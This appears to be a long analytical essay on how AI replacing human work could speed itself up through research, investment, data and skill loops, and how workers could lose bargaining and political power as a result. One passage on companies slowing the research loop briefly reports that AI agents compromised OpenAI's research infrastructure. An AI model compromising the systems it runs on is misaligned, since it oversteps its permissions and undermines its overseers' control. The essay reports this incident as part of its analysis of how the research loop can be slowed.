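Replacing human thinking could speed up further replacement, and in some ways may already be doing so on a small scale. This would happen through bootstrapping effects, which are loops in which each round of replacement makes the next cheaper or more likely. AI can help design better AI, earn money that buys more computers, and learn from the recorded work of the people it later replaces. It can also leave people with less practice and less reason to train. Parts of all four loops are visible, but only economic models show any of them accelerating without limit. Displaced workers might also lose the political power needed to slow the process.

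A loop does not have to accelerate. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI may need to do more and more of the research just to keep progress at its old pace.

### The research loop

AI takes over part of AI research, so better models arrive sooner and then take over more of it. This affects other workers by lowering the cost of replacing an hour of their thinking.

Suppose the compute needed to replace an hour of someone's work costs $400, and that person earns $50 an hour. No employer would pay that. But after three halvings, to $200, $100 and then $50, AI costs no more than the worker, and the compute-equivalent wage begins to limit the worker's pay. At one halving a year, this takes three years. If using AI for research doubles that pace, it takes 18 months, which is less time than most degrees take.

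Software was improving quickly long before AI could do research. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. At that rate, a $400 cost would fall to $50 in just under two years. But the figure is for training a model, and the cost of running one may fall at a different rate.

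### Has AI sped up AI research?

AI companies use AI heavily in their own research. By mid-August 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Researchers were also running more experiments each, though some of the increase could be due to OpenAI having far more computing capacity than a year earlier.

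These figures measure activity, and an agent can run all day without achieving much. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these figures. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little of the high-level planning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Google had automated some parts of the work, but people remained involved. However, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that on November 29 Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps scientists build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Google had released four Gemini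 4 models in the five weeks to November 18.

The two statements can both be true. AI wrote more than 75 percent of the laboratory's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. If writing code is a third of a software job, as Narayanan suggests, AI that wrote it all instantly would still leave two thirds of the work. If research problems were also getting harder, they could use up the time saved, and AI would then be a major factor in progress that was no faster than before. Frequent releases don't show that progress has sped up, because a company can release the same improvements in smaller steps. The safety report is better evidence on the pace of research than a chief executive's interview, but Google was assessing itself in both.

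Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, gives a general way to calculate such effects. The gain depends on the share of research tasks AI does, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the whole project. For example, if every step of a ten-week project has to be finished and AI does six weeks of the work ten times as fast, the project takes 4.6 weeks. Making AI a hundred times as fast only cuts that to 4.06 weeks.

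Scientists in other fields have run into the same problem. In a survey reported in *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week and that they spent most of that time on more research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a need to check what AI had produced.

The evidence on whether AI can do research alone is less impressive. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked leading AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the published technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempt achieved 15 percent of that technique's gain, after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one technique, so it doesn't show how agents would do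 on other research problems, but it is closer to a researcher's job than most benchmarks are. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that benchmarks may not reflect how much research companies have automated.

The blog Planned Obsolescence proposes three milestones for a field of work:

- **Adequacy:** AI can make some progress without any people, however slowly.
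- **Parity:** losing the AI would slow the field more than losing all the people.
- **Supremacy:** the field would do better without the people.

Tractors have not reached even adequacy in farming, the blog's author points out, because without people they would just sit there. The author thinks AI research probably hasn't reached adequacy either, and that agents left alone would get stuck within weeks. But the author expects adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. Those dates are one person's guess, and experts at the workshop described in *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) disagreed about whether automating research would lead to rapid acceleration at all.

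### When would the research loop explode?

In the simplest models, whether software alone can cause the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good envisioned depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort put into software doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research, computing capacity stays fixed, and twice as many AI researchers get twice as much done. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many researchers. The next doubling needs more research than the last, so the extra researchers may or may not be enough to speed it up. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the model gives these times:

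| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 14.3 | 17.0 | 20.2 | 24.0 |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| 1.9 | 12 months | 8.6 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 3.2 |

Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1. The last two rows use the ends of a range of estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who studied the history of three subfields of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites their work and concludes that gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably approaching it.

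The formula behind the bottom row must fail within about three and a half years, because it gives an infinite number of doublings in that time. Nobody knows how many doublings would happen before it failed. Three would be enough to cut the cost of replacing the $50 worker from $400 to $50, if the price of computing didn't rise.

The fixed number of computers may also stop the loop much earlier. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, so a million AI researchers with nothing to run experiments on might achieve little. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains that this objection holds only if thinking and computing are complements. If AI researchers can make up for scarce computing by designing cleverer or smaller experiments, the loop can continue. The limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion if useful experiments have to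 grow in proportion to the largest models, but it is unclear whether they have to.

Being able to do more research tasks is not enough for AI to keep speeding up its own progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, how much research it gets from each unit of computing on those tasks. If capability rises while the amount of computing stays the same, that computing has to be spread over more tasks. The loop of AI improving AI can sustain itself only if efficiency rises too, because that has the same effect as adding researchers. A laboratory could therefore automate all its research tasks without setting off an intelligence explosion.

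### Restrepo's result and the case against it

Restrepo studies science in general and finds that automating it makes the economy grow faster, but at a steady rate. In the long run:

growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)

Here β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If compute grows 20 percent a year and β is 2, technology improves by 10 percent a year and output grows by 30 percent. Without automated science, output would grow by 20 percent, the same as compute. For growth to keep accelerating, compute would have to grow at an ever faster rate.

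But Restrepo's model doesn't allow either the research loop or the investment loop to operate fully. The amount of compute needed for each task falls to a fixed minimum and stays there, so AI can't keep making itself more efficient. Compute grows at a rate set outside the model, so a richer economy doesn't build computers any faster. The model is a good description of a world where software has stopped improving and chip-making hasn't sped up, but it is little help in predicting how fast the economy might reach that point.

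*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops. Progress in one research field helps other fields, and higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth explodes if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and just 5 percent of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years, meaning that growth in the model becomes infinite. Hard-to-automate tasks don't prevent this if automation advances quickly enough.

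Neither the six years nor the endless doublings in the table are forecasts, because real growth would hit some limit that the simulation leaves out. The simulation is still useful because it shows that several weak feedback loops can together produce explosive growth when none of them would alone. Restrepo's result therefore doesn't rule out an explosion in every case, though Davidson and colleagues have not shown that one is likely. The disagreement is about how much each round of progress helps the next, which economists can't yet measure well.

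Companies can also slow the loop deliberately. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a system it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on a model called Astra that might have had critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, computing for that class of models fell by 59 percent, but extra work on other models offset about 85 percent of the drop. Restrictions on one model may therefore do little to slow research as a whole.

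### The investment loop

AI earns money, its owners spend it on more chips and data centres, and the new capacity does more work and earns more. Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to The News International. But Alphabet makes most of its money from advertising, so its spending is not proof that AI already pays for its own expansion.

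For the loop to sustain itself, chips have to earn back more than they cost. Suppose a company owns $100 billion worth of chips that last five years. If each dollar's worth earns 30 cents a year after electricity and other running costs, the company takes in $150 billion before the chips wear out, enough to replace them all and expand its stock by half. At 20 cents, it can only replace them. At 15 cents, it takes in $75 billion, and its stock shrinks unless investors or another part of the business make up the difference.

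This loop can slow down as it succeeds. As companies add chips, the rent on each one tends to fall, which makes it cheaper to replace workers but leaves the owners less money to buy more chips. New uses for AI can keep rents up for a while. Lenders can also pull out before the earnings arrive, and power stations and chip factories take years to build. Chips wear out, unlike better algorithms, so the loop can reverse if owners don't replace them.

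Two further loops could loosen these limits, one in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build more chip factories. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These estimates are judgments informed by the mathematical work of Halperin and Houlden, two of the economists behind the six-year simulation, so they don't independently support the simulation.

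Chip production has the highest odds, but it also needs the most physical work. Obsoleting AI without capable robots could design a factory but would still need people to build it, so this loop would probably be slow to start. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that the software loop might take months to transform society and that loops outside software might take five to 20 years, which is still less than half a working life.

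### The data loop

People leave records of their work, such as emails, code and conversations with customers. AI companies train models on these records, and the models take over some of the work. People then correct the models' mistakes, which produces more records to train on.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied a customer-support company's AI assistant, which had learned from agents' past conversations which replies tended to work. The data covered more than 5,000 agents, a minority of whom got the assistant. It suggested replies as they worked and raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15 percent on average. Beginners gained the most, while the best agents got slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. The assistant seems to have passed the best agents' methods on to the others, and the researchers ask whether workers should be paid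 for supplying such data. Nobody in the study lost a job to the assistant, so it shows only the first half of the loop.

Some people are paid for work that trains AI. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write instructions and build financial models for training its AI. A thousand hours of this work costs $150,000, roughly what a bank might pay one junior banker for a year. The bank has to pay the junior banker again the next year, while the AI company can use the examples for as long as they are useful and sell the resulting AI to every bank.

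In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), Farboodi, Koh and Xia model what happens when data both improves AI at the tasks it already does and lets it take over new ones. In some versions of the model, people keep some tasks forever. In others, automation eventually becomes complete, but its last stages are slow because the share of tasks left to people falls as a power of time. If that share were 10 percent after 10 years and halved each time the number of years doubled, it would be 5 percent after 20 years and 2.5 percent after 40. When owners also reinvest in more capital, the economy grows explosively while long-run wages stagnate.

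People can weaken the loop by recording less. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about 25 percent compared with similar sites where people had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, 2024). Programmers who ask a chatbot instead leave no public answer for the next model to learn from, although the chatbot's owner may keep the conversation.

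Having fewer records of human work would slow AI progress most in tasks where quality is hard to check, such as negotiation or management. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often test whether an answer is right, so models can learn from their own attempts. Workers in those two fields might gain little by keeping their methods to themselves.

### The skill loop

People learn many skills by doing the easier parts of a job. If AI does those parts, they get less practice. If AI also lowers the pay for a skill, fewer people learn it. Employers then find fewer capable people and have more reason to use AI.

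The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025), a study of four centres in Poland that began using AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 percent in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4 percent in the three months after.

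The doctors may have come to rely on the AI to direct their attention. But the centres did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more hurried, and the researchers did not assign patients to AI at random. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than before they started using it. This suggests that something besides lost skill had changed, such as the workload or the mix of patients.

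Experiments with learners give clearer evidence. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned Turkish high-school classes to different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without AI. The harm largely disappeared when the chatbot gave hints instead of answers.

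Adults can have the same trouble. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without one, and they did not finish significantly faster. People who asked the AI for explanations learned more than those who only had it write the code. These experiments cover learning over short periods, so they don't measure how much experienced workers forget over years.

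Fewer people may also be choosing to train. In an October 2025 survey by the Computing Research Association, 62 percent of the university computing departments that replied said undergraduate enrolment had fallen that autumn. Students may have been reacting to AI, layoffs at technology companies, or both, and some may have moved to new degrees in AI. The fall in hiring of young office workers could do more lasting harm, because people who never get a junior job can't become the experienced staff that employers still want.

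No study has yet traced the whole skill loop, from lost skills to employers replacing more people. The loop could also correct itself. If too few people train as accountants, experienced ones become scarce and their pay rises, which gives students a reason to choose accounting again. But training takes years, and during the shortage employers might find ways to do without accountants. With obsoleting AI, employers could fill every vacancy with a machine, so they would not need to raise pay.

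## What happens to the bargaining power of people who live by their work?

People who live by their work would lose bargaining power as it became cheaper to replace them. They could lose it before employers had replaced anyone, because pay depends partly on what an employer could do if the worker said no. They may lose political influence in a similar way, because governments have reasons to listen to people whose work and taxes they need. Some evidence supports the effect on pay, though much of it is weak. The political argument is mostly conjecture, and the closest comparisons, oil states and pensioners, support different conclusions.

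### Splitting the gain

In a perfectly competitive market, rival employers would bid pay up to the compute-equivalent wage, the most any of them would pay. But changing jobs is hard and some towns have few employers, which leaves many workers bargaining for a lower wage. Each side has a fallback, which is what it gets if they don't agree.

Suppose a worker produces $60 an hour and could get $20 an hour elsewhere. Without the worker, the employer produces nothing. If they reach an agreement, together they gain $40 an hour over their fallbacks. If they split this gain equally, the worker's wage is $40, the $20 fallback plus half the gain, and the employer keeps $20.

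Now suppose a machine could do the same work for $30 an hour. The employer could use it and keep $30, so that becomes the employer's fallback. The gain from hiring the worker shrinks to $10 ($60 − $20 − $30). An equal split gives a wage of $25, and the employer keeps $35. The worker is as productive as before and the employer hasn't bought a machine, but pay has fallen by $15 an hour.

| Cost of the machine per hour | Gain to split | Wage if the worker gets half the gain | Wage if the worker gets three quarters |
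|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | $40 | $40.00 | $50.00 |
| $40 | $20 | $30.00 | $35.00 |
| $30 | $10 | $25.00 | $27.50 |
| $20 | $0 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Less than $20 | None | No deal | No deal |

The last column could represent a worker with a strong union. The union adds $10 an hour to pay when there is no machine, $2.50 when the machine costs $30, and nothing when it costs $20. If the machine costs less than $20, the employer would rather use it than pay the lowest wage the worker would accept.

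A better fallback helps the worker only up to a point. If more generous unemployment benefits raised the fallback from $20 to $26, a worker competing with a $30 machine would earn $28 instead of $25. But the job would disappear once the machine cost less than $26.

The threat to replace workers also has to be believable. An employer who would need two years to rebuild the office around a machine can't use that threat to win this year's pay talks. AI that could take over a whole job without much reorganisation would make the threat more immediate.

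### Does the threat of automation hold down pay?

Economists find automation's effect on bargaining power hard to measure, because the threat of automation can hold down wages even if no firm carries it out. *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (Leduc and Liu, 2023) models the American economy with firms that can fill an open job by looking for a worker or, if the cost is low enough, by automating it permanently. The option to automate makes an unfilled job less costly to the firm, so it can offer lower wages. In the model, the threat grows in a boom, when workers are scarce and would otherwise get larger raises.

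The option to automate also encourages firms to create positions, since a job they can't fill may still be worth automating. In the model, cheaper automation can therefore reduce unemployment while wages fall behind productivity, so low unemployment does not prove that workers have kept their bargaining power.

Leduc and Liu also looked at wages in 12 American industries from 1985 to 2019. As computers got cheaper, wages in industries with more automatable work fell slightly relative to wages in the others. Their estimates imply that halving the price of computers lowers wages in the most automatable industry, relative to the least automatable, by about 0.06 percent within a quarter. Wages adjust slowly, so the gap could eventually reach a few percent. But the result is significant only at the 10 percent level, and the data don't separate the effect of the threat of automation from the effect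 of automation itself.

In *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, Arnoud (2019) used American survey data and an index of how automatable each job is, and found that the threat of automation lowers wages even where employers have not adopted the technology. The effect was larger where unions were stronger. The bargaining example gives the same result, because a $30 machine lowers the wage of the worker with a strong union by $22.50 an hour and the other worker's by $15.

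German evidence is less clear. Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, measured employers' power by the gap between what workers add to revenue and what they earn. In the average German manufacturing plant, workers got 79 cents of each extra euro they brought in. Exposure to industrial robots had almost no effect on this gap overall, but it widened the gap for workers doing routine tasks in East Germany, where unions are weaker. Byambasuren tested several groups of workers in two regions, so one positive result could be partly due to chance.

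Workers with strong unions may therefore have more pay to lose and also be better able to defend it. The two studies measure different things, so they don't show which effect is larger.

### Why well-paid jobs attract machines

Automation can also remove the extra pay that workers have won through bargaining. Suppose two jobs need the same skills, but a factory with a union pays $30 an hour and a warehouse pays $20. A machine could do either job for $25 an hour. The factory buys it and saves $5 an hour, while the warehouse keeps its workers. A displaced factory worker who moves to the warehouse loses $10 an hour. The economy is $5 an hour worse off, because it has spent $25 on a machine to free up a worker whose time is worth $20.

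In economics, a rent is the part of a worker's pay that exceeds what they could earn elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, estimate that between 1980 and 2016, automation in the United States pushed people out of jobs that paid about 35 percent more than they could earn elsewhere. They attribute a fifth of the fall in relative wages among the groups most exposed to automation to this loss. Within those groups, people between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay lost the most, because they were more likely to have held jobs that paid a rent.

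Their estimates also suggest that automation did little for productivity. The cost savings alone would have raised it by 3 percent over the period, but moving people out of good jobs wasted 60 to 90 percent of that gain. Similarly, high pay had made the handloom weavers worth replacing, although their pay came from scarcity, not a union.

### Do institutions matter more than technology?

The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for stronger unions, thinks people blame technology for what employers and governments have done. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, Bivens and Zipperer (2024) attribute slow American wage growth since 1979 to weaker unions, a lower real minimum wage and policies that allowed high unemployment.

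Their best example is the late 1990s, when the internet was spreading and productivity was growing unusually fast, but unemployment was low and most workers got real raises. Workers have also been changing occupations less. About 13 percent of American employment shifted between occupations in the 1940s, compared with a rate of 6 percent a decade in the early 2010s. If technology were displacing people on a large scale, that rate should have risen.

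Bivens and Zipperer also show how the same device can help employers or workers. Trucking companies installed electronic recorders to check that drivers were getting enough rest. Some now use them to avoid paying drivers for time when the truck isn't moving. But the recorders could prove that a driver spent six hours waiting at a port, which would support a claim for more pay. Bivens and Zipperer think that in the 1950s the drivers' union would have been strong enough to reject the recorders.

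Acemoglu and Restrepo give technology a much larger role, attributing 52 percent of the growth in wage inequality between groups of American workers since 1980 to automation. Bivens and Zipperer object that many such estimates assume a competitive labour market, in which employers have no special power. Acemoglu and Restrepo partly answer this by including rents, but they treat the size of each rent as fixed, so their estimate can't show how much workers lost because their unions got weaker.

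For technology that still needs workers, the institute's argument is fairly strong. In the bargaining example, a union raises pay a lot when there is no machine and somewhat when the machine is expensive. The union's effect shrinks as the machine's cost approaches the worker's fallback, and obsoleting AI could make the two equal for all mental work. Bivens and Zipperer acknowledge that AI could be the exception.

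### Why strikes work

A strike takes away the employer's profit until the two sides agree. In the example without a machine, the employer loses $20 an hour for each worker on strike, still pays rent, and may lose customers. The workers lose their wages. The side that can hold out longer usually gets better terms.

Once a machine can do the work for $30 an hour, a strike by workers paid $40 makes little sense. The employer earns $20 an hour from each worker and would earn $30 from the machine, so a strike would only give the employer another reason to switch. A strike would still hurt an employer who needed months to install the machine.

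Partial automation can make the remaining workers more powerful. If a port needs only ten technicians to keep its machines running, those ten can stop as much cargo by striking as hundreds of dockers used to. Obsoleting AI without capable robots could give similar power to the electricians who maintain data centres. Accountants and lawyers would have much less, because AI could do their work during a strike. The electricians' power might not last if AI could guide displaced office workers through the same repairs.

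### The Hollywood writers

The Writers Guild of America, the union for American film and television writers, went on strike for nearly five months in 2023. AI could not yet write scripts that studios wanted to film, so the strike stopped much of the industry's work. The writers won some of the first detailed rules on AI in a major union contract.

WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists rules on the use of AI in screenwriting. AI does not count as a writer, so a studio can't give someone an AI-generated screenplay and pay only the lower fee for a rewrite. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't make them use it. The studio must also tell writers if any material it gives them came from AI.

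Fortune (2023) reported that the contract did not stop studios from training AI on scripts they already owned. The union kept the right to argue that such training was illegal, and the two sides agreed to meet at least twice a year.

The next contract came without a strike. Fortune (2026) called the April agreement a surprise and reported that it was reached within weeks. The contract kept the 2023 rules and added that studios must notify the union if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. According to WGA, the union can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. But the studios did not agree to pay for this use, although Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026) describes such payment as a key union demand.

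The writers had other priorities. There were fewer jobs than before, and the union's health fund was running short of money. The studios agreed to put an extra $280 million into the fund, and minimum pay will rise by a total of 10.5 percent over four years. About 90 percent of those who voted approved the contract, according to WGA (2026). Actors approved their own four-year contract by a similar margin, although The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that only about 19 percent of eligible members voted. The actors' union president said their contract strengthened protections against AI.

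The 2023 writers' strike shows that workers can win rules on AI while employers still need them. Those rules mostly protect a writer's pay and credit on projects the contract covers. They don't oblige a studio to make a film, or stop audiences from watching films that other companies make with AI. The writers' contract expires in May 2030. If AI can write scripts that audiences like by then, the studios will be able to hold out against a strike much longer than they could in 2023.

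### The newspaper printers

Britain's newspaper printers had been even harder to replace. Few people buy yesterday's paper, so a strike of a few hours could cost the owner a whole day's sales, and owners often gave in. But by the 1980s computers let journalists type their articles directly into the printing system, which removed the need for skilled typesetters.

Rupert Murdoch's company secretly equipped a new plant at Wapping in east London and recruited people from outside the print unions to run it. When more than 5,000 print workers went on strike in January 1986, the company dismissed them and moved *The Times*, *The Sun* and two Sunday papers to the new plant. The strikers picketed for a year, but the papers kept coming out. The unions gave up in February 1987 without getting the jobs back.

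Murdoch needed more than computers to defeat the printers. He also had a trained replacement workforce, most of the journalists agreed to move, and recent laws had restricted picketing and sympathy strikes. This fits the Economic Policy Institute's view that institutions determine who benefits from a machine. But no law could have restored the typesetters' power to stop a newspaper, because it no longer needed them.

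### Why governments share power

Economists have explained the spread of voting rights as a kind of bargain too. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson asked why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to poorer people who were likely to tax them. They argue that elites feared revolution and could not prevent it with promises. Rulers might offer cheap bread during a riot and withdraw it once the crowd had gone home. The vote was harder to take back, so it made promises of future help more believable.

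In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck tested whether the threat of revolution helped bring about Britain's Reform Act of 1832. They found that places close to the Captain Swing riots were more likely to elect politicians who favoured reform.

Fear may not have been the only reason elites extended the vote. In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued that many members of the elite gained from a wider vote, because politicians who could no longer win by doing personal favours for a few voters had to offer something useful to everyone, such as clean water for growing cities.

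Neither explanation requires voters to have jobs. Unemployed people can riot, and they may have more reason to than people with jobs. Obsoleting AI would mainly take away people's ability to disrupt the economy by refusing to work. A government with capable robots might also have less to fear from riots, because it would no longer depend on soldiers and police officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

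### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine take this argument further in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). The name comes from the "resource curse", the theory that countries rich in oil or minerals often end up with worse governments because their rulers can live off the resource instead of the population. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect.

Some argue that since the industrial revolution, even selfish rulers have had good reasons to look after their people. A powerful country needed educated workers, healthy soldiers and customers with money to spend. It also had to give scientists and entrepreneurs enough freedom to try new ideas. If AI did the work, a government that spent money on schools might fall behind a rival that spent it on data centres.

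Individual income taxes and payroll taxes supply more than four fifths of US federal revenue, and most of that comes from wages. If labour's share of income fell close to zero, the government would have to get most of its money from the owners of AI. Those owners could then threaten to move their data centres abroad, which would give them some of the leverage that workers had lost.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, applies the idea to culture and the economy as well as government. These systems serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems could not run without human workers, officials and soldiers. Replacing those workers, officials and soldiers with AI could weaken this second source of influence, even if AI never rebelled and each replacement made sense by itself. A company might replace its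 managers to keep up with competitors, and a ministry might replace its officials to save money.

Losing influence in one system could also weaken people's influence in the others. Companies that no longer need workers can use their profits to lobby for weaker labour laws, and AI-written news can make those laws popular. This argument is about incentives, and nobody has measured the whole process. It also doesn't settle who would be in charge. If AI does what its owners want, most people could lose their influence while a small group gains a great deal.

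### A loop that may or may not run away

These arguments imply a feedback loop. When people have less leverage, governments redistribute less to them. People then have less money for campaigns, lawyers and unions, so they have less leverage the next time a government cuts benefits.

An example shows why this loop doesn't have to end in poverty. Suppose everyone gets $30,000 a year from the government, and people need money to defend the payment politically. If each year's payment is half the previous year's, it falls to $15,000, then $7,500, then $3,750. But if elections also guarantee $12,000 a year on top of that half, the payment falls to $27,000, then $25,500, then $24,750, and settles at $24,000.

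The result depends on how much political influence people keep when they have little money and no work to withhold. The numbers are invented, but oil states and pensioners give some idea of what might happen.

### Oil states

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those exporting more oil tended to be less democratic. Governments with oil money could keep taxes low, pay for popular benefits and spend more on security forces.

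Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that oil-rich and oil-poor countries differ in too many other ways to compare directly. They instead followed each country over time, in some cases from 1800, and found no sign that growing dependence on oil or minerals made countries less democratic.

Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the damage began in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit, so oil did less to make governments independent of taxpayers. The reply is plausible and fits the argument about AI, which also depends on who receives the income. Still, an effect that depends so heavily on the period and method is weak support for a forecast.

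Norway shows that oil doesn't have to weaken democracy. It had a stable democracy before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it put much of the revenue into a public fund. But most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes, so their government still depends on them.

The Gulf monarchies are closer to what Drago and Laine fear, although their citizens are not poor. Most employed Kuwaitis work for the government, which pays them largely out of oil revenue. They have good incomes but limited power, and in 2024 the emir suspended their elected parliament. Oil states therefore give more reason to worry about people losing political power than about them becoming poor.

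Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are counterexamples to the idea that governments share wealth mainly with the people whose work they need. Foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of the population in these countries and do most of the work, but citizens get most of the benefits because they are citizens. Citizens of a country that owned a lot of AI might do well for the same reason, while people elsewhere got little.

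The comparison understates the danger in one way, because oil states still need some workers, and those workers can strike. Strikes by Iranian oil workers in 1978 cut off much of the Shah's revenue and helped bring down his government. Obsoleting AI combined with capable robots might leave nobody with that power.

### Pensioners

Pensioners have kept considerable political influence without working. Since 2011 British governments have generally raised the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, average earnings growth or 2.5 percent, a guarantee few workers have. In the 2020 American presidential election, about 76 percent of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51 percent of those aged 18 to 24.

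The benefits themselves helped create this influence. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Campbell showed that older Americans used to be less politically active than other adults. As Social Security, the public pension, became more generous, they had more money and free time, and more to lose if politicians cut it. They became the most active age group and successfully defended the programme. Here the feedback loop ran in the opposite direction, with higher payments bringing more leverage.

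Pensions are the best evidence that people could defend an income they did not earn by working. But pensioners have advantages that a jobless population might not have. Most of them paid into the system for decades, so other people think they deserve the money. Younger voters also expect to be old one day, and many have parents who would need their help if pensions were cut. The owners of AI would have no such reason to expect to need a universal income.

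Pensioners also live in countries that still need workers. Their example shows that votes can protect incomes where elections decide who governs, but not whether governments would keep holding fair elections if they no longer needed most voters for anything else.

### What ownership could replace

If people can't live on wages, they need some claim on what the machines produce. The main proposals differ in who would have to agree to them and how easily somebody could undo them.

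| Proposal | What people would get | Who would have to agree | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal income | A regular payment from taxes | A legislature, and in practice other countries where AI's owners could move | A later budget |
| Public stake in compute | A share of the profits, through the government or a fund | A legislature, and the owners unless the government forces them | A government that spends the profits on something else |
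| Shares for everyone | Dividends, and something to sell | Whoever pays for the shares or gives them up | People selling their shares, or later share issues that dilute them |

A universal income of $1,000 a month for each of the roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, or around a tenth of the country's current output. If AI made the economy ten times larger, the same payments would cost about 1 percent of output. Trials of cash payments have tested how people behave when they get the money, but not whether a country would keep paying them once it no longer needed their work.

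The payment would also exclude people in other countries. American voters might tax American AI companies to support themselves, but they would have less reason to support a call-centre worker in the Philippines whose job those companies had automated.

A public stake in compute would give a government income without a new tax each year. The American government took a similar stake in August 2025, when it acquired about 10 percent of the chip maker Intel, mostly in exchange for grants it had already promised. But owning shares doesn't commit a government to passing on the profits. Alaska's oil fund had paid residents a dividend since 1982, under a formula written into law. In 2016, when the state was short of money, the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut.

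Shares that people own themselves are harder for a government to take away. But the richest tenth of American households own roughly nine tenths of the shares that households hold. A law passed in 2025 gives American children born from 2025 to 2028 an investment account with $1,000 from the government. This starts to widen ownership, but at a steady real return of 5 percent a year, the $1,000 would be worth only about $2,400 after 18 years.

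People may also sell their shares too soon. In the early 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many were short of money and sold theirs cheaply, and a small number of buyers ended up with much of the country's industry. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also stop people from raising money in an emergency.

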